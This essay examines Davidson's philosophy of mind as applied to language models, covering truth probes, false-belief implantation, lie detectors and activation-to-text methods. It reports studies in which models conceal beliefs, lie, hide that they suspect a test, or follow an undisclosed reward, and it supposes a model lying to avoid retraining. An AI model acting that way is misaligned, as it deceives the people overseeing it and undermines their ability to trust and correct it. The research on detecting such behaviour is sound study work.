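Child defends Davidson by arguing that statements like (D) are too specific to be laws, which have to be general enough for us to confirm them by their instances. A statement about one complete physical state, with its whole history and surroundings, might have only one instance in the history of the world. Nobody could use it to predict what another thinker believed.

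The reply is more convincing for people than for networks. No two people are exactly alike, but companies routinely run many copies of the same model. These copies differ in some physical details, but they can have the same weights and activations, which are probably all that matters inside the machine. If we knew that one copy believed Paris was the capital of France, we could be confident that the next copy, trained in the same way and used in the same surroundings, believed it too. So a statement like (D) can have many instances, and it supports predictions about new copies.

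However, (D) supports predictions only about copies of the model. If engineers trained the model for one more hour, every weight might change slightly, and (D) would no longer apply. We would still expect the model to believe the same thing about Paris, but not because of (D). A thousand identical copies would not help, because they all repeat the same case. Similarly, Davidson's numbers identified the first twelve animals in the queue of sheep and goats but did not help with the thirteenth.

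Yalowitz objects that a strict law about the lighting of a match would also have to describe a situation so fully that it might never occur again. If extreme detail disqualifies (D), it seems to disqualify the strict laws of physics as well. But a law of physics usually contains variables, and (D) has none. Someone who knows how force, mass and acceleration are related can put in the numbers for an object nobody has ever seen and work out what will happen to it. (D) would resemble a law of physics only if it were one result of a general formula that gives any network's beliefs from its state, history and surroundings. Supervenience implies that every complete physical state goes with a definite set of beliefs, but it doesn't imply that any formula shorter than a list of all the cases would let us work out which beliefs those are.

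Child's reply therefore succeeds in part. If Davidson accepts strong supervenience, he must accept exceptionless generalizations from physical states to beliefs, and he may be unable to deny that they are strict. He can still deny that there is a strict law from which we could work out what a new kind of thinker believed, but this is a weaker claim than the one he started with.

Other defences of Davidson concede more. Cynthia and Graham Macdonald suggest that strict laws like (D) may exist, as long as nobody can state them and use them to predict or explain mental events. But this makes the anomalism of the mental a claim about human limitations. Yalowitz compares it to saying that our choices are free because we do not know what we will choose, even if the past has already settled it.

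Davidson suggests that the correlations that come with supervenience are only hedged, meaning that they hold only if nothing interferes. This makes sense for a correlation between a belief and part of a network, since the rest of the network could interfere. But it is hard to see what a hedge could mean for (D), which already includes everything physical. If one of two identical networks lacked the belief, no further physical fact could explain why.

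Davidson could also have given up supervenience, which he never argued for, but another supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a problem he would then have faced. We can use psychology to predict that Maria will open her umbrella, because she believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. We can use physics to predict the same movement of her arm, described in physical terms. If her beliefs did not depend on her physical state, it would be a miracle that the two predictions agreed so often.

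### When both sides have only hedged laws

None of these arguments shows that strict laws linking beliefs with physical or computational states are impossible, unless we count Davidson's undefended claim about causal concepts. But nobody has found such a law, apart from empty ones like (D). Even in physics, nobody seems able to state a true law that predicts particular events without exception. So for now, anyone who tries to connect beliefs with what happens inside a thinker has to work with hedged laws.

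Kim, McDowell and Child think that Davidson left no room even for hedged psychological laws. They take everyday generalizations about belief to be norms, and so not laws. Fodor and others think he denied only strict laws. Davidson accepted hedged laws between mind and body, which favours the second reading.

Much of what he said about rationality is compatible with such laws. A hedged law about brain state B would let us say that the woman with the ticket to Tahiti was an exception, so we would not have to choose between the law and everything else we knew about her. Rational connections would also remain different from physical ones. We can imagine a certain brain state going with a different belief much more easily than we can imagine someone leaving an umbrella at home because they wanted to stay dry and believed the umbrella would help.

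Hedged laws can also explain things. Neil Campbell has argued that we understand how a hurricane works in terms of physical processes, but that if Davidson is right, we can't understand how reasons work in a similar way. Yalowitz answers that physical explanations of hurricanes also have exceptions, but still help us understand why a hurricane is happening. Similarly, if a model judges that France won more medals than Australia, a researcher could explain why by pointing to activations that usually accompany that judgment. This explanation would not show that the judgment was reasonable, and it might not hold for the next model.

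## Whether evidence about belief needs strict laws

Findings inside a network could be evidence about its beliefs even if researchers have only hedged laws to work with. A smoke alarm going off is good evidence of a fire, even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off and nobody could list everything else that might. Davidson accepted evidence of this kind. His argument raises a problem for an earlier step, when researchers try to establish which internal states go with which beliefs.

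### An invented probe

In an invented example, researchers have built a truth probe for a language model and tested it on many sentences, after deciding on other grounds which ones the model believes. The probe reads "true" for 90% of the sentences the model believes and 20% of those it does not. The researchers then choose a new sentence. Before using the probe, they think there is a 50% chance that the model believes it.

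Imagine 200 sentences like this one, of which the model believes 100. The probe reads "true" for 90 of those 100, and for 20 of the others. So 90 of the 110 "true" readings are for sentences the model believes, and a "true" reading raises the probability of belief from 50% to about 82%. In symbols, where B means that the model believes the sentence and T means that the probe reads "true":

P(B | T) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

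A "false" reading would lower the probability to about 11%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the model believed only one in ten sentences of this kind, a "true" reading would raise the probability to 33%.

This calculation uses no strict law. The probe makes mistakes, and the researchers may not know why. If the rule connecting readings with beliefs is heteronomic, meaning that it could be perfected only in a different vocabulary, they may never be able to explain the mistakes in terms of activations. But they only need to assume that the error rates will be about the same for the new sentence as for the old ones. Doctors make a similar assumption whenever they use a blood test. The assumption can be wrong, since a probe that works on plain statements about cities may do badly on sarcastic ones, but researchers can check this by testing the probe on sarcasm.

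### The calibration problem

To calculate the figures of 90% and 20%, the researchers had to decide, without using the probe, which sentences the model believed. Presumably they asked about each sentence in several ways, checked whether the model relied on it in other tasks, and argued with the model to see whether it would back down. They also had to interpret the results, for instance by deciding that one odd answer was a misunderstanding rather than a change of mind. This is the kind of interpretation Davidson describes, and it assumes that the model is largely consistent. The calibration problem is that researchers can trust a probe for belief only if they already trust some interpretations of behaviour.

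An instrument can still improve on the judgments that people used to calibrate it. People first checked thermometers against what felt hot or cold, but a nurse now trusts the thermometer over a feverish patient who feels cold. Similarly, a probe that agreed with interpretation in clear cases could help in unclear ones, such as when a model contradicts itself or may be lying. Davidson could reply that physicists improved thermometers by using other physical laws, such as those about how gases expand, without having to keep asking people how they felt. He would expect anyone improving a belief probe to keep returning to interpretation. So when a probe fails, it matters whether researchers repair it by describing the activations better or by reconsidering what the model believed.

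To calibrate a probe for what a network believes, researchers can use cases from the network itself. If we assume that it has beliefs, many of them will be obvious from what it says and does, and researchers can estimate the probe's error rates by checking its results against these.

The possession question needs different cases. Researchers would need some systems that everyone accepts as believers and others that everyone agrees believe nothing, so a single network is not enough. The probe in the example does not help, because its error rates apply only if the model has beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and that a model without beliefs would produce the same readings by behaving as if it had them. For this person, a "true" reading raises the probability that the model believes the sentence from 25% to about 41%, but the probability that it believes anything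 stays at 50%.

Humans are the obvious candidates for accepted believers. A brain does not have the layers of a language model, so the same probe would not work on both, and researchers would have to look for something more abstract, such as a state that tracks the truth of many sentences and affects both speech and action. Even if they found this state in people and not in thermostats, calculators or quiz cards, that would not show that it makes people believers, because people differ from quiz cards in almost every way. Having had a childhood, for example, would separate the two groups equally well. A language model has some of the features that always occur together in people and lacks others, and we cannot tell from these samples which features matter. Someone with a theory of belief, such as a functionalist, could use the human cases to support it, but their conclusion would depend mostly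 on the theory.

Human beings are more useful for learning how far to trust reports. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice, and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The experimenters could tell that these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choices. Even here, they used one piece of behaviour to correct another, and nobody doubted that the participants had beliefs.

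### From one truth direction to two

An early attempt to read truth from a language model shows how a probe can fail and how researchers can repair it. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a model's activations for true and false statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), a later retest, describes the classifier as a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It reports that Azaria and Mitchell used two 32-layer language models and trained a separate version of the classifier for each of five layers. To check that the classifier had not just learned facts about particular topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

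The labels in this experiment recorded whether the statements were true, not whether the model believed them. To treat the classifier as a guide to belief, we have to assume that the model mostly believes simple truths, which is a rough version of Davidson's principle of charity. The assumption is reasonable for sentences like "Paris is in France", but it is still an interpretation of the model.

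Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that this classifier and another method failed to generalize "in very basic ways". They used LLaMA 30b, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Friedman and Duede report that the classifier, trained on affirmative statements, did not generalize to negated ones. A probe that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true fails the test of coherence, a standard that comes from logic rather than from the activations.

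Later researchers did much better. Friedman and Duede describe work by Marks and Tegmark (2024), who argued that sufficiently large models represent truth and falsehood along a line, or "truth direction", in the space of possible activations. Interventions could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. Bürger and colleagues then concluded that there are two directions, a general truth direction and one that is sensitive to polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated).

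A simplified example with invented scores shows why a probe that learns only from affirmative sentences could miss this:

| Sentence | General truth | Polarity-sensitive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

For the affirmative sentences, both scores separate truth from falsehood, so a probe that adds them classifies every sentence correctly. For the negated sentences, the sum is always zero, so the probe does no better than chance. A probe that gave more weight to the polarity-sensitive score would get every negated sentence wrong. A probe that uses only the general score classifies both kinds of sentence correctly.

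This repair should interest anyone who accepts Davidson's argument, because the researchers removed an exception by describing the activations more fully, without having to revise their view of what the model believed. However, they needed a rule of logic to recognize the exception, and they were still using truth as a proxy for belief.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports other exceptions, from tests that included the same kind of classifier. The experimenters chose the layer that worked best for the original statements, then tried the classifier on altered versions. They concluded that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three mistaken assumptions in existing methods and propose a probe with more than two categories. This seems sensible, because a probe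 limited to "true" and "false" has to assign one even when the model has no opinion. But to test a "no opinion" category, researchers need sentences on which the model has no opinion, and truth labels do not identify them.

### Implanting a belief

Researchers can avoid using truth as a stand-in for belief by trying to give a model a false belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with 24 false claims on Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Some were quite plausible claims about recent events, while others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

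The experimenters compared three methods: stating the claim in the model's instructions, editing weights connected with it, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Then they tested whether the model used the claim when nobody mentioned it. For the claim about cakes, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its recent training had included a falsehood, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

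Putting claims in the model's instructions and training it on documents containing them both affected its answers to the indirect questions. Under pressure, the model often dropped claims from its instructions but usually kept to those from the documents, unless they were absurd. Editing the weights directly worked badly throughout.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and applied it to the implanted claims. For most kinds of claim, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, whether the claim came from the instructions or the documents. So the probe did not distinguish claims the model would defend from ones it would soon give up. Slocum and colleagues relied on the model's behaviour instead, and concluded that the instructions had not really changed what the model believed.

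The researchers then built a stricter probe for a smaller model, into which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true claims. They added 20 topics without implanted claims and tested the probe on each of the 60 topics after training it on the other 59. It identified most of the false claims implanted with documents, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

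The stricter probe could tell most false implants from the truth, but Slocum and colleagues warn that this may not mean the model disbelieved the false claims. They found that the probe responded partly to how "normal" a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The true implants were there to help rule out explanations like this, and researchers could add further controls without asking what the model believed. But eventually they would have to decide whether the remaining difference was a sign of doubt or just a trace of how the model had learned the claim. They would need to know how the difference affected the model's reasoning, and whether that effect was what we would expect from someone with doubts.

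Sometimes the behaviour is unclear too. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when the experimenters asked the model to find the errors in a passage that stated the law. We could not tell from a probe reading which response to treat as the model's real opinion, and the model may have no single opinion about gravity.

In an experiment by Sutradhar and Roger (2026), reported in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, internal evidence served a purpose that behavioural evidence could not. They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its instructions. They trained the model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each claim in the marked part before the documents about it. They measured success by counting answers in which the model acted on a new claim without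 mentioning the instructions as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning its instructions. This raised the score further but made it harder to trust, because they were now training the model to do what they were measuring. So they looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words were much more prominent when the original model processed a false claim than when it had no claim in its instructions. In the models they had trained, a false claim in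 the marked part produced no more of these words than a true one did.

This seems to be a good way to use an internal finding. The original model openly rejected the false claims, so Sutradhar and Roger could calibrate the lens against its behaviour, then use the lens where behaviour was no longer reliable evidence, without needing a strict law. A sceptic could still suggest that the training had changed how the model registers doubt, and that a lens fitted to the original model would miss this. The sceptic could also point out that when a user challenged the trained models, they gave up their claims more readily than models trained on a single claim.

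### Lies, roles and changed minds

Lying means saying something other than what one believes, so anyone testing a lie detector needs examples in which they already know what the model believes. These tests therefore face the calibration problem directly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one set of examples in which a reply counts as a lie if the experimenters told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. Applying this rule means inferring the model's belief from its behaviour on another occasion and assuming that the belief has not changed.

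Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption can be wrong. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. If Gemini then says that it is Qwen, the rule would suggest that it is lying. But they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim without strong evidence or tricks, and they think the instructions had probably changed its belief about what it was. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

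Another test gives a model the role of a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that all the documents were safe, but it also narrated the agent's stiff posture and steady gaze. When Smith and colleagues told models in roles like this to stop role-playing, the models nearly always stopped. Like an actor, Gemini was probably not trying to deceive anyone.

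In a third case, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and said that the right answer would help to make a biological weapon. A model called Gemma gave a wrong answer, which looks like a lie intended to prevent harm. But it often then told the user that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan, and a liar would hide that.

In all these cases, Smith and colleagues had to decide what the model could reasonably be said to believe before they could judge whether a detector was right. More accurate readings of the activations would not have supplied these labels. This strongly supports Davidson's view of calibration, but it does not show that a detector with good labels would fail.

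Role-play also raises the question of whose beliefs a probe detects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers from the same character. The researchers recommend training probes on examples in which truth is not correlated with other features that a probe might pick up instead. Anyone who wants to detect only falsehood could do this without deciding what the model believes, but to detect lies they would have to decide whether a model playing a conspiracy theorist believes the conspiracy.

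Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to solve the problem of labels by training 13 models to have hidden beliefs and checking those beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. According to the paper's online summary, most earlier models trained for such tests did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. Cooney tried four detectors: two probes that read activations, one detector that used the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning.

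All four detectors did better on more capable models when the experimenters had simply told the models to lie. On the 13 specially trained models, the three detectors that relied on activations or probabilities did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. The judge is the method closest to interpretation, but Cooney points out that it did well partly because the experiment selected beliefs that appeared in the written reasoning.

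### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers a question that researchers have chosen in advance. A newer method produces descriptions in ordinary English without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together:

1. The "verbalizer" receives an activation from the original model and writes a short description.
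2. The "reconstructor" receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The score compares the reconstruction's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means no improvement on that guess, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The systems for three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

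This training does not seem to avoid the calibration problem, even though it rewards only accurate reconstruction and nobody labels the model's beliefs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained it on descriptions by another Claude model. They had asked that model what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The verbalizer therefore learned to describe activations by imitating an interpreter's guesses. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

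They used the method to investigate whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They took 50 random points from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any point referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its responses. Only two of 50 records of ordinary programming work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.

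Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot compare these results with the model's actual beliefs, which nobody can observe. Instead, they changed things that ought to affect whether the model suspects it is being tested. For example, they rewrote an exam question about an unknown chemical as a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Across 11 evaluations, the more realistic versions never produced more signs of awareness than the originals and often produced fewer, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The signs also increased when they added activations associated with being tested and decreased when they subtracted them.

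Rewriting the questions relies on what we could reasonably take the model to believe. We expect a realistic message to lower its suspicions because it would lower ours. The test also shows only the direction in which its suspicions change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that signs of awareness in 20% of responses do not mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. They do not have error rates like those in the invented example.

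Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can help to reconstruct an activation without explaining what the activation does. Suppose a description mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the words, in which case the claim about the decision could be false without affecting the reconstruction score. To test that claim, researchers would have to change the activation and see what happened.

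Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made some changes of this kind. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the instructions showed that the model would get a reward for an even one. Claude almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers then took the description of an activation, replaced "reward" with "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. Claude gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might have represented the instructions, or a tendency to give a certain answer, and that the intervention would have had the same effect in either case. This is a fair objection to the experiment on its own. To distinguish a belief from a tendency, researchers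 would have to test whether the same activation affected other choices in ways that fit a belief about the reward.

The descriptions also contain invented details. A description of a passage about Korean history, for instance, may mention a source that the passage does not. Researchers have found two ways to reduce these errors, and neither requires a view about what the model believes. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a judge compare the descriptions with the original text and reward accurate claims. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims that the judge could check, but the descriptions became vague when they used the judge throughout training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reconstruction task so that the system learned which range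 of activations would fit a description, instead of predicting a single activation. This change, which is defined purely in terms of activations, limited the growth of invented details during training. But both repairs address claims about the text, such as whether a passage mentions a king. A judge cannot check in the same way whether the model suspects a test.

Bazzani and Mossing's other results suggest that the method works better for some tasks than others. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify an English essay author's native language, a blogger's age group and a book's period. It usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the activations contained information that the model could not readily report.

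In another test, they marked the correct answers to 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square, then put the square beside a wrong answer to the 31st. When the model got that question wrong, they removed the square to find out whether it had caused the mistake. Neither improving the method nor training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds made the descriptions better at revealing this. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in a different situation.

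A larger study, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), found something similar. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two of the names in it were "max" and "min". When the researchers changed these to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. They then asked other AI models to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions.

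This matters for belief because what someone believes depends partly on what they would do if things were different. Davidson thinks we learn about such patterns by interpreting behaviour, and on this evidence the behaviour was at least as informative as the activations. But Karvonen and colleagues let the tools only read activations, because a predictor that could change activations might have been able to run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore does not count against intervening on activations, and better tools might find patterns these missed.

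### What would count against Davidson

Davidson denied only that we could have reason to think a psychophysical generalization is more than roughly true, so a very accurate probe would not refute him. Evidence against him would have to come from how researchers dealt with the probe's mistakes.

Suppose researchers use one family of models to develop a rule for working out a model's beliefs from its activations, training and surroundings. They then apply the rule to models with a new design. Other people, who have not seen the results, interpret the same models from their behaviour over a long period. Whenever these interpretations differ from the rule's results, the researchers look for the reason.

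It would count against Davidson if researchers could keep repairing their rule successfully without ever mentioning what it would be reasonable to believe. Each time, they would find a condition they could state in terms of activations, grammar or training, such as that the sentence contained a negation, and add it to the rule. They would not change their minds about what the earlier models had believed, and the improved rule would make fewer mistakes on the next new design. If this continued until they could find no more exceptions, they would have good reason to think the rule was more than roughly true. The discovery of the polarity-sensitive direction is one step of this kind, although it improved a probe for truth rather than belief.

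Davidson's view would gain support if the researchers could remove the remaining exceptions only by revising their interpretations. For example, they might decide that Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen, because it had come to believe that it was. So far, the tests of lie detectors look more like this. But the record covers only a few years, and many of the researchers were trying to build useful tools rather than find a rule without exceptions.

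Davidson's other claim, that interpreting behaviour is the only way to find out what a machine believes, is easier to refute. Suppose that a model denies a statement, seemingly sincerely, and interpreters who know the model well agree that it means what it says. A probe with a good record classifies the statement as one the model believes, and months later the researchers find an old conversation in which the model explained why it was going to lie. The probe would have detected a belief that the interpreters had missed. Davidson could rightly reply that the old conversation is also behaviour, and that the researchers needed behaviour to calibrate the probe. But the probe would still have given them good evidence of the lie before they found the conversation.

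## Whether beliefs must be inner causes

If a probe shows that a model lied, people will want to know why. The model may have wanted both to please the user and to avoid being retrained, but lied for only one of these reasons. Someone who knew everything the model believed and wanted might still not know which reason it was. Davidson thought such questions are about causes. Internal findings can show what caused an output, so his theory of action may give them a role that his account of interpretation seemed to rule out.

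### Several reasons for one movement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Davidson's argument with a man who wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave to a friend. Moving his hand would do all three, so any of these aims would justify the movement, yet he may have moved it only to swat the fly. What makes that aim his reason, rather than the other two?

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson answered that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. What he called the "primary reason" for an action consists of a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind, such as wanting to swat the fly and believing that this movement will do it. The man has three such pairs, but only one made his hand move.

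Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, denied that reasons are causes. They thought we explain an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, when a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn, we understand the movement once we see it as signalling. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes an action in this way. But a driver might approach a turn, know that he ought to signal, and raise his arm only to wave to someone on the pavement. He would have a reason to signal, but it would not be why he raised his arm.

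Opponents can answer this argument by finding another way to distinguish the real reason from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that von Wright, Wilson and Ginet, among others, have tried, so the argument is not conclusive. Davidson said only that the causal account was the best one available unless someone found a satisfactory alternative.

He also allowed that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning.

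An interpreter can often find out which reason was active by watching a little longer. If the fly moves to the wall and the hand follows it, the man was probably not waving. But Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe a harder case. Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. She goes there only to talk to her assistant, but if she had not wanted to do that, she would have gone anyway to send e-mail. We therefore cannot identify her reason by asking whether she would have gone without it.

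A recording of Alice's brain could help here. Suppose researchers had learned from simpler cases what usually happens in her brain when she thinks about her assistant and when she thinks about e-mail. If they found only the activity associated with her assistant, and could trace its effects to her movements, they would have good evidence about why she went. They would be relying on hedged generalizations that they had calibrated by interpreting her, much as researchers calibrate a truth probe, but they would still have evidence that her trip to the office did not provide.

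Nobody doubts that Alice has both wishes and the beliefs that go with them. The question is which of them she acted on, and this is separate from the possession and content questions. Davidson's claim that we learn what a machine believes only by interpreting its behaviour does not rule out using internal findings to answer the question of which ones she acted on.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A 2025 Anthropic study shows how a model's explanation of an answer can differ from what produced the answer. The company's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, describes how researchers examined the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it did tasks such as adding two-digit numbers without writing out any steps.

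The researchers first trained a second system to imitate the model's internal processing using "features". These are patterns that each respond to something people can usually recognize, such as a number that ends in 6. They then worked out which features contributed to which others, and to the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
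- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model combines the results to get 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

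The researchers checked the paths by intervening. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed the features for approximate size, the path for the last digit worked much as before. But when they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would have given a last digit of 2. According to the summary, the method captures only a fraction of the model's processing, and some of what it finds may come from the researchers' tools.

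Even so, the traced paths explain why the model answered 95 much better than the story about carrying does. Changing the features changed the answer, mostly in ways the researchers could make sense of, whereas the only evidence for carrying is the model's own account. Carrying does *justify* the answer, because anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is correct, but in Davidson's terms it isn't the reason why the model answered 95.

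The comparison with the man and the fly is not exact, because the man really had all three wishes. It is also unclear whether the features in the two paths are attitudes. A feature for sums ending in 5 may be more like the processing that lets people recognize a face, which explains how they recognize it but is not one of their reasons. The model may still have answered 95 because it wanted to answer the user's question and believed that 95 was the sum. The study does not test that explanation, and shows only that the model was probably wrong about the steps it used.

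### What a false explanation shows about belief

Anthropic's summary suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. Someone might conclude that the model is only repeating other people's words and believes nothing.

The addition study does not support this conclusion by itself. People also give false explanations of what they do, like the participants who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. Davidson's poisoner is wrong about a motive, but must have beliefs to be poisoning Charles for either reason. A false explanation would show a lack of beliefs only if anything with beliefs knew how it reached them. This is not true of people, most of whom have no idea how they recognize a friend's voice.

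The study also leaves the content question open. When the model says that it carried the 1, it may have a false belief about itself. It may have taken the question to be about how people do such sums, and have a true belief about that. Or it may have no belief about the matter. Researchers could look for other effects of what it said, for example by asking the model which sums it expects to get wrong and seeing whether it picks those that involve a lot of carrying.

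Later researchers found similar shared machinery in another company's model. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found the model uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for days of the week, and adds that this mechanism consists of several parallel computations that identify the answer only in combination.

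Newer Claude models can report some of what happens inside them. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers used the Jacobian lens to look for patterns linked to particular words. They asked Claude to think of a sport without naming it, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. They also gave Claude a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

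In these cases the same kind of internal state affects both what Claude says it is thinking and what it works out. But Anthropic also found that such patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. In one test, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote in Spanish. The researchers did not test this, but simple addition may be another task that a model does without using states it can report, which would help explain why Haiku described it wrongly.

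*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) warns against overinterpreting experiments that train models to describe their own activations. Models can describe their own activations better than those of other models, but the paper attributes this to their architecture, because a model already works with its own activations and would have to learn to translate another's. A correct report would help researchers who want to know which state produced an answer, whether or not we call it introspection.

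### Sixteen sentences in one network

Ramsey and colleagues used the case of Alice to argue that some networks could not have beliefs. They say that everyday psychology assumes "propositional modularity", meaning that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content, that help to cause other beliefs and actions.

They think we make this assumption whenever we say that someone gained or lost a single belief. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also make it when we ask which belief led someone to a conclusion. Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either fact that the butler is lying. We assume there is usually a fact about which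 one he used, even if he has known both for weeks.

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to show how a system could store information without any such states. It had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They coded each sentence as 16 digits, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They then trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Cats have paws", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

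No part of Network A stores the information that dogs have fur. Each weight contributes to the answers for many sentences, and each answer depends on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur played a role when the network answered a question about cats.

They trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The differences between it and Network A were spread throughout the network. If the networks had stored sentences separately, Network B might have been a copy of Network A with one extra item. Researchers could train any number of other networks that also stored the information about dogs' fur, and Ramsey and colleagues think these would have nothing in common that could be described in terms of units and weights.

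Their argument is:

1. Beliefs are separate states, each of which can be active on one occasion and inactive on another.
2. Networks like A and B have no such states.
3. So if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs.

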